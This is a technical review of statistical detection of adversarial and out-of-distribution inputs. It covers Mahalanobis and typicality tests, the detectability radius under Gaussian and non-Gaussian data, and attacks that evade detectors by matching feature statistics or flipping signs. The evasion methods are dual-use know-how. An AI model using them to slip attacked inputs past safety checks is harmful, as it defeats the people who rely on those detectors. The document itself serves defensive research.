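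Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution over images that has a plain grey image as its mean. Images drawn from this distribution never look plain grey. Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in deep generative models, which are networks that learn a distribution and can produce new samples from it. One such model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave a plain black image the highest density of any input tested, but never produced one.

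### What a two-sided test repairs

Nalisnick and colleagues propose a two-sided test that flags an input if its negative log density is much higher or lower than the training average. In the Gaussian example, a test that flags 2.5% of clean inputs at each end accepts squared distances from about 937 to 1,115. It therefore flags the mean, whose squared distance is zero, and it might also flag the short feature vectors that passed the Mahalanobis detector in Müller and Hein's experiments.

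A two-sided test has somewhat less power than a one-sided test against attacks that push features outwards. If an attack adds 100 to the average squared distance, the one-sided test catches it about 69% of the time and the two-sided test about 57%.

The two-sided test still ignores direction. An input with one feature at 32 and the other 1,023 at zero has a squared distance of exactly 1,024, the clean average, but a clean feature would practically never be 32 standard deviations from its mean. Both tests accept this input, as does any other test that uses only the squared distance and accepts the clean average.

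*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, under a mild condition, for any score there are distributions, different from the clean one, that the test flags no more often than clean data. The score reduces an input to a single number, so it cannot reveal a change that leaves that number's distribution unchanged. In one example with two standard Gaussian features, each sample moves to a point where the features are equal, keeping its original distance from the origin. No score based on the clean density can detect this change, although a test for equal features would catch every moved sample and never flag a clean one.

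### Evasion at no cost

These examples show that an acceptance region can contain inputs unlike clean data, but they don't show that attackers can reach them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested whether they can, using an attack that changes an image so heavily that people no longer recognise it, while the model still confidently gives it the original, correct label. In a pilot with five people, recognition of CIFAR-10 images fell from 85% for clean images to 9% for images changed about as much as those in the tests below.

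A Mahalanobis detector on the final features of a ResNet flagged every attacked image when the attacker ignored the detector. Its threshold was set on separate clean images for a 5% false-alarm rate. When the attacker took the detector's score into account, the detector flagged none of the attacked images. The model still kept its label for at least 99% of the images, and the changes to the images were as large as before. A second detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters.

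Changing the surrogate or the layer helped only briefly. The table gives the share of attacked images that each of three Mahalanobis detectors flagged. The attack succeeded on every image in all three rows.

| Detector the attacker took into account | Final features, shared covariance | Final features, one covariance per class | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Final features, shared covariance | 0% | 0% | 22% |
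| Shared covariance at both layers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of calibration images nearly hid this result. The detector with one covariance per class seemed to catch every evasive image when its threshold was set on the same images used to fit the detector. But its actual false-alarm rate was 77%, so it was also flagging most clean images.

Before the attacker adapted, the detector's performance also depended on the network. It flagged only 43% of attacked images on a small vision transformer, and this again fell to 0% after the attacker adapted, with no drawback for the attacker. Borji's human pilot used images made without regard to the detector, so it does not establish that people find the evasive images equally hard to recognise, although the changes to both sets of images are about the same size.

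### Evasion at a price

Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, found that the attacker did have to give something up to evade detection. They studied robot systems that predict the next few moments of a scene. A planner or safety check may then rely on these predictions, which the attacker tries to spoil by slightly altering the camera image. They measured the attack's effect as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean predictions, so 0 means no change in direction. The detector scores a prediction by how strongly the model's own denoiser responds to it, and does not use a Gaussian.

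The table shows what happened over four tasks as the attacker gave more weight to evasion. Clean predictions had an average score of 0.369.

| Weight on evasion | Effect on the prediction | Average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 0.562 | 1.00 |
| Low | 0.241 | 0.407 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 0.156 | 0.345 | 0.31 |
| High | 0.064 | 0.337 | 0.06 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot evade the detector without giving up the attack's effect, because a spoiled prediction must look unnatural. The table supports a weaker conclusion. In the third row, the attacked predictions already tend to look more normal than clean ones, but more than half of the effect remains. Elsewhere in the study, the strictest check treats a prediction as untrustworthy if the effect is above 0.1.

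The argument also overlooks predictions that are wrong but natural, such as a realistic view of a different scene. These could pass the detector. When Chen and colleagues tried to steer predictions towards another scene, they closed only about a fifth of the distance on average, so such predictions seem hard to reach with this attack. That difficulty is a limit of the attack rather than a property of all wrong predictions.

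At an AUC of 0.06, attacked predictions score so low that a two-sided test could flag many of them. But an attacker who expected that test would have no reason to push the score so low. The average clean score falls between the second and third rows, so matching it would leave an effect of roughly 0.16 to 0.24. The two-sided test would therefore lead this attacker to choose an attack with a stronger effect.

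Evading the detector did not weaken the attack in Borji's experiments, but it reduced the attack's effect by up to 77% in those of Chen and colleagues. The difference is probably due to what each detector measures. Borji's attacker wants to change the pixels, while the detector measures features, and very different images can have nearly the same features. Chen and colleagues' detector scores the same robot prediction that the attacker wants to spoil, so an attacker who lowers the score can do less damage to the prediction. However, they measured this trade-off in changes to the prediction, not in failed robot tasks, and they report AUCs instead of power at a fixed false-alarm rate.

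### A poor score or real overlap?

An attacked input can pass a detector for two reasons. The surrogate may give a poor score, and a better score would catch the input. Or the distributions of attacked and clean inputs may themselves overlap, in which case no score can catch every attack without flagging some clean inputs.

A detector can make errors both because its score is poorly chosen and because clean and unusual inputs overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which clean values are Gaussian with mean 0 and unusual ones are Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A defender who knows the clean distribution exactly and flags low-density values is using distance from 0 as the score, which has an AUC of 0.855. The best possible score is the value itself, with an AUC of 0.921. The defender's AUC is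 therefore 0.145 below perfect, with 0.066 due to the score and 0.079 due to overlap. A Gaussian centred far to the left would fit the clean data very badly but rank inputs almost exactly as the best score does.

To tell the two explanations apart, the defender can train a classifier on clean and attacked inputs and test it on new examples of each. If the classifier separates the two kinds of input, the detector's score missed a real difference between them. If a flexible classifier trained on plenty of data can't separate them, real overlap is the more likely explanation.

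Li and colleagues ran this experiment on unfamiliar natural images rather than attacks, using a linear classifier on the features of networks trained on ImageNet. On the hardest set of images, the classifier's AUC stayed below 0.95 even for the largest network, which suggests that the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap somewhat. But the usual detectors did worse than the classifier. Choosing the most useful principal components with hindsight raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 points on average. The best components for one set of images made detection worse on others, so a defender could not have chosen them without knowing which kind of images to expect.

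Distinct inputs can have overlapping features. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537 on the dogs. A better surrogate for those features would hardly improve detection, but training the network to tell cats from dogs might.

The type of classifier also matters. In the earlier example, where clean values cluster around −3 and +3 and attacked values lie between them, a linear classifier would do little better than guessing, even though the two groups do not overlap. To test an adaptive attack, the training examples must include evasive inputs. If the classifier can separate these from clean inputs, the old score was at fault, but the new classifier is not necessarily secure, because the attacker could adapt to it too. Neither of the 2026 studies reports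 this experiment on its evasive inputs.

Without such an experiment, the cause of a failure can be hard to determine. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 often assign a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the training images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that even a simple multivariate Gaussian can fail in similar ways, and argues that such failures do not prove the model is badly fitted. Zhang and colleagues think a bad fit is more likely the cause, because the true CIFAR-10 distribution should never produce a house number. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

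A small error in a surrogate can make images that never occur seem more likely than clean ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely clean images and 10,000 images that never occur. A surrogate that wrongly gives 1% of its probability to the second group, spread evenly, rates each of those images as more likely than any clean one. Yet the average log-probability of clean images, a standard measure of fit, is −13.826 under this surrogate, compared with −13.816 under the true distribution.

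### Nearly as hard as classifying

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) offers a way to check claims that a detector has high power against adaptive attackers. A model with a detector is robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the clean input correctly without flagging it, and flags or correctly labels every changed version within ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a model could build a classifier that never flags anything and is robust at distance ε/2, with no higher error rate.

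The classifier keeps the model's label for any input that the detector passes. For a flagged input, it searches within ε/2 for one that the detector passes and uses the model's label for that input. If the flagged input is within ε/2 of the clean original, the search must succeed, because the original is in range. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the model labels it correctly. This argument holds for any clean distribution and any score.

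The search would usually take too long to be practical, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power, so a claim about detection at ε should be as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2. For example, 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10, for pixel changes of up to 8/255, implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. The theorem covers detectors that test each input separately, so it does not apply directly to batch tests such as those in DDAD and USAD.

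## If clean data really were Gaussian, which attacks could be detected?

If clean data are exactly Gaussian and the defender knows it, a missed attack cannot be due to a wrong assumption about the distribution. Mendelson and colleagues ask how large an attack can be in this case before some test is sure to detect it.

### The model and the detectability radius

A clean sample *X* has *n* independent features, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker looks at *X*, picks a vector *t* from a set *T* of permitted changes, and replaces *X* with *X* + *rt*, where the number *r* scales every change. The tester knows *T* and *r* but sees only the vector that arrives. A test with acceptance region *A* is reliable if it meets the two conditions given at the start, which in symbols are

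P(*X* ∈ *A*) ≥ 0.9 and P(*X* + *rt* ∈ *A* for some *t* in *T*) ≤ 0.1

The detectability radius *r*(*T*) is the supremum of the values of *r* for which no region meets both conditions. A reliable test therefore exists for every *r* above *r*(*T*). Mendelson and colleagues conjecture that no reliable test exists for any smaller *r*, but they have not proved this for every *T*.

In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker can move an input by at most ε. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) makes this definition rigorous. Here *T* typically sets a minimum instead. In the basic example, *T* contains every vector of length at least 1, so the attacker must change *X* by at least *r*. With only a maximum, the attacker could leave the sample unchanged, and no test could detect the attack. A minimum makes sense when small changes are useless to the attacker, as when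 a false meter reading has to be wrong by enough to matter.

The attacker in this model has no other requirement to meet. A real attack must also fool a classifier or mislead an operator, so a change that no test can detect may still achieve nothing. The results on when detection is possible don't have this limitation, because they cover every permitted change, including those useful to an attacker.

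### Measuring the set of changes

The answer depends on a measure of how much choice *T* gives the attacker. The Gaussian width is the average, over random *X*, of the largest inner product between *X* and a vector in *T*:

*w*(*T*) = E sup ⟨*X*, *t*⟩, with the supremum over *t* in *T*

It measures how far the set extends in a random direction. Mendelson and colleagues use a scaled version, which gives more weight to short vectors because small changes are easier to hide:

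*w̄*(*T*) = E sup ⟨*X*, *t*⟩/‖*t*‖²

The part of *X* lying along *t* equals ⟨*X*, *t*⟩/‖*t*‖² copies of *t*. If *X* = (3, 1) and *t* = (0.5, 0), the ratio is 6, and six copies of *t* make (3, 0). To reverse that part of *X*, the attacker subtracts twice as many copies, which is twelve in this example. This suggests that an attacker who reverses the best available direction can hide changes up to about *r* = 2*w̄*(*T*).

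The main theorem confirms this for some sets. The detectability radius is at most about 2*w̄*(*T*) for any *T*, and at least about that for highly symmetric *T*. A set is highly symmetric if membership depends only on which features a vector changes and whether the vector is long enough. If such a set contains (3, 4, 0), it also contains (−5, 1, 0), which changes the same two features and is slightly longer.

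### Detection by the proximity test

Above that size, a simple test works. It accepts *x* if *x* is closer to the origin than to any point of *rT*, which is the same as requiring

⟨*x*, *t*⟩ < (*r*/2)‖*t*‖² for every *t* in *T*

Suppose the attacker starts from a clean sample *x* for which −*x* would pass the test. Then ⟨*x*, *t*⟩ > −(*r*/2)‖*t*‖² for every *t*. Adding *rt* to *x* raises the inner product with *t* by *r*‖*t*‖², to above (*r*/2)‖*t*‖², so the test rejects the fake. The attacker can therefore succeed only when −*x* would fail. Since −*X* has the same distribution as *X*, the attacker succeeds no more often than the test raises a false alarm, and one calculation bounds both error rates. This half of the theorem uses symmetry only here, and doesn't need it if *T* contains −*t* whenever it contains *t*.

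It remains to show that clean samples usually pass. They do so when the largest ratio ⟨*X*, *t*⟩/‖*t*‖² is below *r*/2. The average of that largest ratio is *w̄*(*T*), by definition, and Gaussian concentration keeps it near its average. If a function of *X* changes by at most *L* whenever *X* moves by 1, it exceeds its mean by more than *v* with probability at most exp(−*v*²/2*L*²), however many features there are. Here *L* is 1/ρ(*T*), where ρ(*T*) is the length of the shortest vector in *T*. Both error rates are therefore below exp(−*u*²/8) if

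*r* ≥ 2*w̄*(*T*) + *u*/ρ(*T*)

An error rate of 10% requires *u* ≈ 4.3. In the basic example, where ρ(*T*) = 1, this margin does not change as *n* grows, while the main term grows like √*n*.

### Hiding by flipping signs

When *T* is highly symmetric, the attacker hides smaller changes by reversing the signs of some features. Let *I* be a set of features that the attacker may change together, *X*_I the part of *X* on those features, and ν(*I*) the length of the shortest vector in *T* that changes exactly those features. Reversing their signs means adding −2*X*_I, which *T* permits if 2‖*X*_I‖ ≥ *r*ν(*I*). The attacker picks the *I* with the largest ratio ‖*X*_I‖/ν(*I*). As before, this largest ratio has average *w̄*(*T*) and stays near it by Gaussian concentration. If *r* is at most 2*w̄*(*T*) − *u*/ρ(*T*), *T* permits the reversal with probability at least 1 − exp(−*u*²/8).

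The fake has exactly the distribution of clean data because the choice of *I* depends only on the absolute values of the features. Given those values, each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability, and flipping it doesn't change that probability. Suppose *X* = (0.3, −2.1, 1.4) and the attacker may change one feature. Flipping the largest in absolute value gives (0.3, 2.1, 1.4), a change of 4.2, and the tester was just as likely to see that vector without an attack. The signs must not influence the choice, because an attacker who flipped a feature only when it was large and positive would leave a noticeable shortage of large positive values.

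Concentration determines how often the flip is large enough, and symmetry makes it undetectable. Together they imply that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 − exp(−*u*²/8), compared with 1 for random guessing.

The same trick works in control systems. According to *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020), an attacker with one sensor can multiply each residual by a matrix and add Gaussian noise without changing the residuals' covariance. The residuals then keep their distribution, so the chi-squared detector raises an alarm no more often than before. The simplest such attack reverses the sign of every residual.

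### Any change of at least a given length

If *T* contains every vector of length at least 1, the scaled width is the average length of *X*, about √*n*, so the detectability radius is about 2√*n*. This is 20 with 100 features and 64 with the 1,024 features of the earlier example. The attacker moves each sample to the opposite side of the thin shell in which clean data lie.

The proximity test here accepts *x* when ‖*x*‖ is below *r*/2, so it is the one-sided Mahalanobis test. Earlier examples showed that this test is weak against changes in one known direction or feature, but no test is much better against an attacker who may use any direction after seeing the data.

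For 100 features and error rates of 10%, the theorem's margins put the radius between 18.6 and 24.2. A direct calculation narrows this to between 21.1 and 21.8. Ten per cent of clean samples are longer than 10.9, so the length test is reliable once *r* reaches 21.8. For *r* below 21.1, more than 20% of clean samples are long enough to flip. A test that rejects at most 10% of clean data must accept at least half of these flips, so it misses more than 10% of attacks.

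### Changing only a few features

An attacker with limited access may be able to change at most *s* features, chosen after seeing the data, and does best to flip the *s* largest. The proximity test adds up the squares of the *s* largest features and flags the sample if the total exceeds (*r*/2)². The radius is of order √(*s* ln(*en*/*s*)), where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. With 100 features, 2*w̄*(*T*) is about 5.5 for one feature, 13 for ten and 20 for all of them. The logarithm appears because the attacker chooses the largest of many features, and the largest of 100 is typically well over two standard deviations from zero.

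*Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen, 2022) sets out the classical result for independent features of equal variance when the attacker commits to a change before seeing the data. The radius is of order *n*^(1/4) if *s* is at least √*n*, and √(*s* ln(1 + *n*/*s*²)) otherwise. The table evaluates both formulas for 10,000 features. Because the formulas omit constant factors, only how each column grows is meaningful.

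| Features the attacker may change | Attacker sees the data first | Attacker commits first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 24 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

If the attacker changes only one feature, seeing the data first helps by at most a constant factor, because the altered value must stay within the range of the largest clean values either way. Seeing the data helps much more when the change is spread over many features. An attacker who commits to a change before seeing the data leaves small traces in each feature that add up, while one who sees the data first can make them cancel. With 100 features, all of which may be changed, the first attacker can hide a change of only about 6.5, while the second can hide one of more than 21.

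### Moving every feature by the same amount

Smirnov (2024) analyses an attacker with less freedom, who must move every feature by exactly *a* and chooses only whether to move it up or down. The set *T* consists of all vectors of +1s and −1s, and *a* replaces *r*. This set is not highly symmetric, since it fixes the size of the change to each feature, and flipping signs is almost never permitted. The attacker can still hide surprisingly large changes. If *a* = *c*/√(ln *n*), then as *n* grows, detection is possible when *c* is above π and impossible when *c* is below π/√2.

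Detection relies on parity. Divide the number line into cells of width *a*, with one cell centred on zero, and colour them alternately black and white, starting with black at the centre. A move of *a* in either direction takes a feature to a neighbouring cell and changes its colour. Clean features are slightly more likely to be black, because the peak of the Gaussian is in a black cell. For small *a*, the probability of black is about

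½ + (2/π) exp(−π²/2*a*²)

The attack switches every feature between black and white, whatever directions the attacker picks. The test therefore counts black features and raises an alarm if they are in the minority. When *a* is one standard deviation, an average of 50.46% of features are black in clean data and 49.54% after an attack. With 20,000 features, this difference is enough to keep both error rates at about 10%.

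The excess of black features must exceed the random variation in their count, which is of order 1/√*n* as a share of *n*. Substituting *a* = *c*/√(ln *n*) turns the exponential into *n* to the power −π²/(2*c*²), which shrinks more slowly than *n*^(−1/2) exactly when *c* is greater than π.

The attacker moves each feature using a Markov chain, a random rule in which the feature's next position depends only on its current one. A feature at *x* moves to *x* − *a* or *x* + *a*, with probabilities chosen so that as many features cross in one direction as in the other between any two neighbouring positions. This balance keeps the features Gaussian. For *a* = 0.5, a feature at 1 moves inwards to 0.5 with probability 63% and outwards to 1.5 with probability 37%, while a feature at 3 moves inwards with probability 83%.

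The attacker can't balance the colours perfectly, because every jump changes a feature's colour and black starts with a small majority. Leaving a share of about (4/π) exp(−π²/2*a*²) of the features in place would correct this, but every feature must move. The probability that any of the *n* features would have to stay in place tends to zero only if *c* is below π/√2, which gives the threshold for impossibility.

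Smirnov leaves open what happens between the two thresholds. The true threshold is probably π, because the attacker can move every feature instead of leaving some in place, and accept a slightly wrong distribution for each. These small independent errors help a tester in proportion to √*n* rather than *n*, and √*n* exp(−π²/2*a*²) goes to zero for every *c* below π.

An attacker who must choose the directions before seeing the data is much easier to detect. The whole change has length *a*√*n*, and the classical radius is of order *n*^(1/4), so a test detects the attack whenever *a* shrinks more slowly than *n*^(−1/4). The table shows roughly how many features the tester needs for error rates of 10%, using the sum of squares against the attacker who chooses first and the parity test against the one who sees the data.

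| Change to each feature, in standard deviations | Attacker commits first | Attacker sees the data first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 260 | 10¹⁷ |
| 0.25 | 3,600 | 4 × 10⁶⁸ |

An attacker who sees the data can therefore move every feature by half a standard deviation in any sample of realistic size with little risk of detection.

### Why seeing the data helps so much

The squared length of the altered sample explains most of the difference. If the attacker adds a vector θ, then

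‖*X* + θ‖² = ‖*X*‖² + 2⟨*X*, θ⟩ + ‖θ‖²

When the attacker chooses θ before seeing *X*, the two are independent and the middle term averages zero. The squared length then rises by ‖θ‖² on average, while in clean data it varies with a standard deviation of √(2*n*). The rise becomes detectable once ‖θ‖² is comparable with √*n*, which gives the *n*^(1/4) threshold for ‖θ‖. Randomising θ in advance doesn't help the attacker, because independent noise always increases the spread of the data.

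An attacker who sees *X* can make the middle term negative. To leave the length unchanged, θ must satisfy ⟨*X*, θ⟩ = −‖θ‖²/2. The inner product is at least −‖*X*‖‖θ‖, so this is possible for any ‖θ‖ up to 2‖*X*‖, or about 2√*n*. When the change is small, a slight inward bias is enough, as in Smirnov's Markov chain.

Keeping the length right is not enough, because a test can examine any other property of the data. The attacker needs to pair clean samples with fakes so that every pair differs by a permitted change and the fakes, taken together, are Gaussian again. Pydi and Jog use a theorem of Strassen that links such pairings to tests. They require the two members of a pair to lie within a fixed distance of each other. By the theorem, the best advantage any test can achieve equals the smallest possible share of pairs that break this rule. The same principle applies when the difference must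 belong to *rT*. An attacker who sees the data may use any pairing, including *X* with −*X*, but one who must choose the change before seeing the data is limited to pairings in which the difference is independent of *X*.

Seeing the data helps an attacker in some statistical problems but not in others. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, study a tester who receives many Gaussian samples, some of which an attacker has replaced. Letting the attacker see the clean samples doesn't increase the number of samples needed to estimate the mean, but it does increase the number needed to test whether the mean is zero. When there are very many features and the attacker replaces a share ε of the samples, the test needs about 1/ε times as many samples if the attacker sees the data, or 100 times as many for ε = 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

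Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that this gap disappears if the tester must use a fast algorithm, because the test that exploits the weaker attacker's ignorance of the data takes too long to compute. Hiding the data from an attacker may therefore help less in practice than in theory.

### The focused width and its failure

The scaled width can greatly overestimate the detectability radius when *T* is not highly symmetric. Mendelson and colleagues give the example of all vectors of length 1 whose first entry is ½ or −½. With 100 features, 2*w̄*(*T*) is about 18. But every permitted change moves the first feature by *r*/2, so the tester can ignore the other 99. Flagging samples whose first feature is beyond ±1.645 keeps both error rates within 10% once *r* reaches 6.6, however many other features there are.

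The focused Gaussian width lets the tester choose which directions to check. It is the smallest Gaussian width *w*(*S*) of any set *S* that is symmetric about the origin and contains, for every *t* in *T*, some *s* with ⟨*t*, *s*⟩ ≥ 1. The test computes ⟨*x*, *s*⟩ for each *s* in *S*, and the condition ensures that every permitted change raises at least one of these values by *r* or more. The test flags *x* if any value reaches *r*/2. In the example, *S* can contain just (2, 0, …, 0) and its negative, which gives a width of about 1.6.

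Mendelson and colleagues proved that detection is possible once *r* is larger than a constant multiple of the focused width. They conjectured that the focused width also gives a lower bound, and so equals the detectability radius up to constant factors for every *T* symmetric about the origin. In July 2026 Huang disproved the conjecture for Gaussian data. The counterexample is Smirnov's set of all vectors of +1s and −1s, and the proof also covers larger symmetric sets whose vectors have only odd integers as entries.

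For these sets, the focused width is exactly E|*X*₁| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for every *n*. For the upper bound, let *S* be the set of all vectors with entries ±1/*n*. For any permitted *t*, the vector in *S* whose signs match those of *t* has an inner product of at least 1 with *t*, and the width of *S* is the average absolute value of a feature. For the lower bound, let *S* be any suitable set and let *h*(*x*) be the largest inner product of *x* with a vector in *S*. Then *h* is at least 1 at every vector of signs. If we fix the signs of *X* and average over the sizes of its features, the average of *h*(*X*) is at least the value of *h* at the average point, because *h* is convex. That point is √(2/π) times a vector of signs, so the width of *S* is at least √(2/π).

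The detectability radius of these sets, by contrast, tends to zero. Huang shows this with a smooth relative of the parity test, which computes

*F*(*x*) = ∑ cos(π*x*ⱼ/*r*), summing over the *n* features

and accepts the sample if *F*(*x*) is positive. Moving a feature by an odd multiple of *r* shifts the angle by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the sign of the cosine. The attack therefore turns *F* into −*F*, whichever permitted change the attacker selects, and the miss rate is at most the false-alarm rate.

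For clean data each cosine averages exp(−π²/2*r*²). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent terms strays from its mean, then shows that both error rates are at most 10% when *r* is at least

π/√(ln(*n*/4.6))

The focused width is 0.80 for every *n*, so it exceeds the detectability radius by a factor that grows at least as fast as √(ln *n*). No constant bounds this factor, so the conjecture fails.

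The focused width fails here because it covers only tests that compare linear combinations of the features with a threshold. On Smirnov's set, the proximity test flags a sample when the average absolute value of its features is too large, and an attacker can keep that average low by balancing inward and outward moves. The cosine test checks for a periodic pattern that no choice of directions can remove. The table lists the smallest change per feature that each test detects at error rates of 10%, using a normal approximation.

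| Features | Proximity test | Cosine test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 1.61 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.60 | 0.84 |

The cosine test is clearly better for large samples, but its advantage grows slowly. Even with a million features, the change it detects is slightly above the focused width of 0.80, and reducing it to half that width would take more than 10²⁶ features. The counterexample disproves the conjecture, but the focused width remains a reasonable estimate for this set at any practical size.

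The cosine test also depends on the attacker moving every feature by an odd multiple of a size that the tester knows. For changes of one standard deviation, an attacker who could leave about 0.9% of the features untouched could balance the Markov chain exactly. The altered sample would then be perfectly Gaussian, and no test could detect the attack, however many features the sample had.

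## Which of these guarantees survive when the data are not Gaussian?

Mendelson and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, a test can detect large changes and an attacker can hide smaller ones. The detection result extends to every clean distribution, though with a weaker bound. The proof that smaller changes can be hidden relies on symmetries that real features often lack. If the attacker must move every feature by a fixed amount, the change can be hidden under one clean distribution but detectable under another with the same mean and variance.

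### Detection for any clean distribution

The proximity test accepts a clean sample *X* when the largest ratio ⟨*X*, *t*⟩/‖*t*‖² over all *t* in *T* is below *r*/2. For Gaussian data, concentration keeps that largest ratio near its average. For other data, let *w̄*_X(*T*) be its average under the clean distribution. If *T* contains −*t* whenever it contains *t*, the largest ratio is never negative. By Markov's inequality it then reaches *u* times its average with probability at most 1/*u*. Mendelson and colleagues conclude that both error rates are at most 1/*u* when

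*r* > 2*u* *w̄*_X(*T*)

The error rate here falls much more slowly with *u* than the Gaussian theorem's exp(−*u*²/8), and *u* multiplies the whole radius instead of only adding a term *u*/ρ(*T*). Keeping both errors within 1% requires *u* = 100 instead of about 6.1. With 100 features of variance 1 and an attacker who may make any change of length at least *r*, the sufficient radius rises from 26 to about 2,000.

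Most of this increase comes from the looseness of Markov's inequality. In this example, the largest ratio is the length of *X*. If the defender knows that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, they can apply Markov's inequality to the squared length, which averages 100, and get a radius of 200. The same argument gave the safe threshold *p*/*A* for control systems. The table compares these radii with those the length test needs for two specific distributions.

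| Clean data | Radius for 1% errors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, by direct calculation | 23 |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, all features stretched together | 47 |
| Any distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each feature | 200 |
| Any distribution with an average length of 10 | 2,000 |

A defender with enough clean data can avoid most of this loss. As shown earlier, the attacker can succeed only with a sample *x* for which −*x* would fail the proximity test. Since *T* contains −*t* whenever it contains *t*, −*x* fails exactly when *x* does, so the miss rate is at most the false-alarm rate for any clean distribution. The defender can hold both rates to about 1% by setting *r*/2 to the 99th percentile of the largest ratio, measured across a large calibration set. The bound on the miss rate also depends on the assumption that the attacker must make a change of at least a known size,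 because calibration alone doesn't guarantee power.

The bound based on the focused width extends to other distributions in the same way. In the earlier example where every permitted change moves the first feature by *r*/2, the tester can still ignore the other features. For Gaussian data, *r* = 10.3 is enough for a 1% error rate. If the defender knows only the first feature's mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality shows that *r* = 40 is enough for the same error rate, however many other features there are.

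### What the attacker needs in order to hide

Mendelson and colleagues extend the second half of the theorem only to independent features that are symmetric about zero and lie between −1 and 1. The set *T* must again be highly symmetric. Under these conditions, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 1 − 2exp(−*u*²/16) if *r* is at most twice the scaled width minus *u*/ρ(*T*).

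The printed theorem uses the Gaussian width, but the proof requires the width of the clean data. Suppose each of 100 features is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Under the printed condition, an attacker could hide a change of length nearly 14. But every clean sample has length 1, so any change longer than 2 produces a sample longer than any clean one. The width of the clean data gives the correct limit, 2*w̄*_X(*T*) = 2.

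The sign-flipping attack works for a wider class of data than the theorem covers. It is perfectly undetectable whenever the signs, given the absolute values, are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. This condition holds for uncorrelated features in the Student's t example, even though a common factor scales them all. The proof uses independence and boundedness to apply Talagrand's concentration inequality, which shows that the available flip is usually large enough.

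For unbounded data, a direct calculation can replace that step. Suppose an attacker may change one of 100 independent features by at least 6 standard deviations. Flipping a feature's sign is a large enough change if its clean value is more than 3 standard deviations from zero. At least one feature meets this condition in 24% of Gaussian samples and 76% of Laplace samples, so heavier tails make this attack easier to hide.

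When data are asymmetric, an attacker can't hide a sign flip but may be able to hide other changes. Many network features are never negative, so a flip would be obvious. An attacker who knows the distribution of an independent feature can instead reverse its ranks, for example by replacing a value at the 10th percentile with the one at the 90th. This preserves the distribution, because reversing uniformly distributed ranks leaves them uniform. For exponential features with variance 1, the average squared change is 3.29 per feature, compared with 4 for flipping Gaussian features. Over 100 features, the change has a length of about 18 instead of 20. When features depend on one another, the attacker must also preserve that dependence, and reversing each feature separately may not do so. Mendelson and colleagues leave open how far their assumptions can be relaxed.

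### Laplace data reveal what Gaussian data hide

Huang shows how much the shape of the data matters when the attacker must move every feature by exactly *r*. The attack reverses the sign of the cosine test's sum whatever the clean distribution is. What changes is how far the sum usually lies from zero in clean data. For independent features with the same symmetric distribution, Hoeffding's inequality keeps both error rates within 10% if

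|E cos(π*X*/*r*)| ≥ √(2 ln 10 / *n*)

If the average cosine is negative, the tester reverses the sign of the sum before using it.

For Laplace features with variance 1, the average cosine is

1/(1 + π²/(2*r*²))

For small *r* this is roughly proportional to *r*², so the test can detect changes down to order *n*^(−1/4). For Gaussian features, the order is 1/√(ln *n*), which shrinks far more slowly. The table gives the smallest change per feature, in standard deviations, for which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees error rates of at most 10%.

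| Features | Gaussian data | Laplace data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The focused width of the Laplace data stays at 1/√2, or about 0.71, however many features there are. It therefore exceeds the detectability radius by a factor that grows at least as fast as *n*^(1/4). Huang proves only an upper bound on the radius, so a better test might detect smaller changes in Laplace data.

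Suppose there are 10,000 features and the attacker moves each by half a standard deviation. If the data are Laplace, the average cosine is 0.048. The clean sum averages 482 with a standard deviation of about 71, and the attack reverses its sign. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 10% with about 2,000 features, though a normal approximation suggests that about 360 would be enough. With all 10,000, the guaranteed error rate is below one in 100,000.

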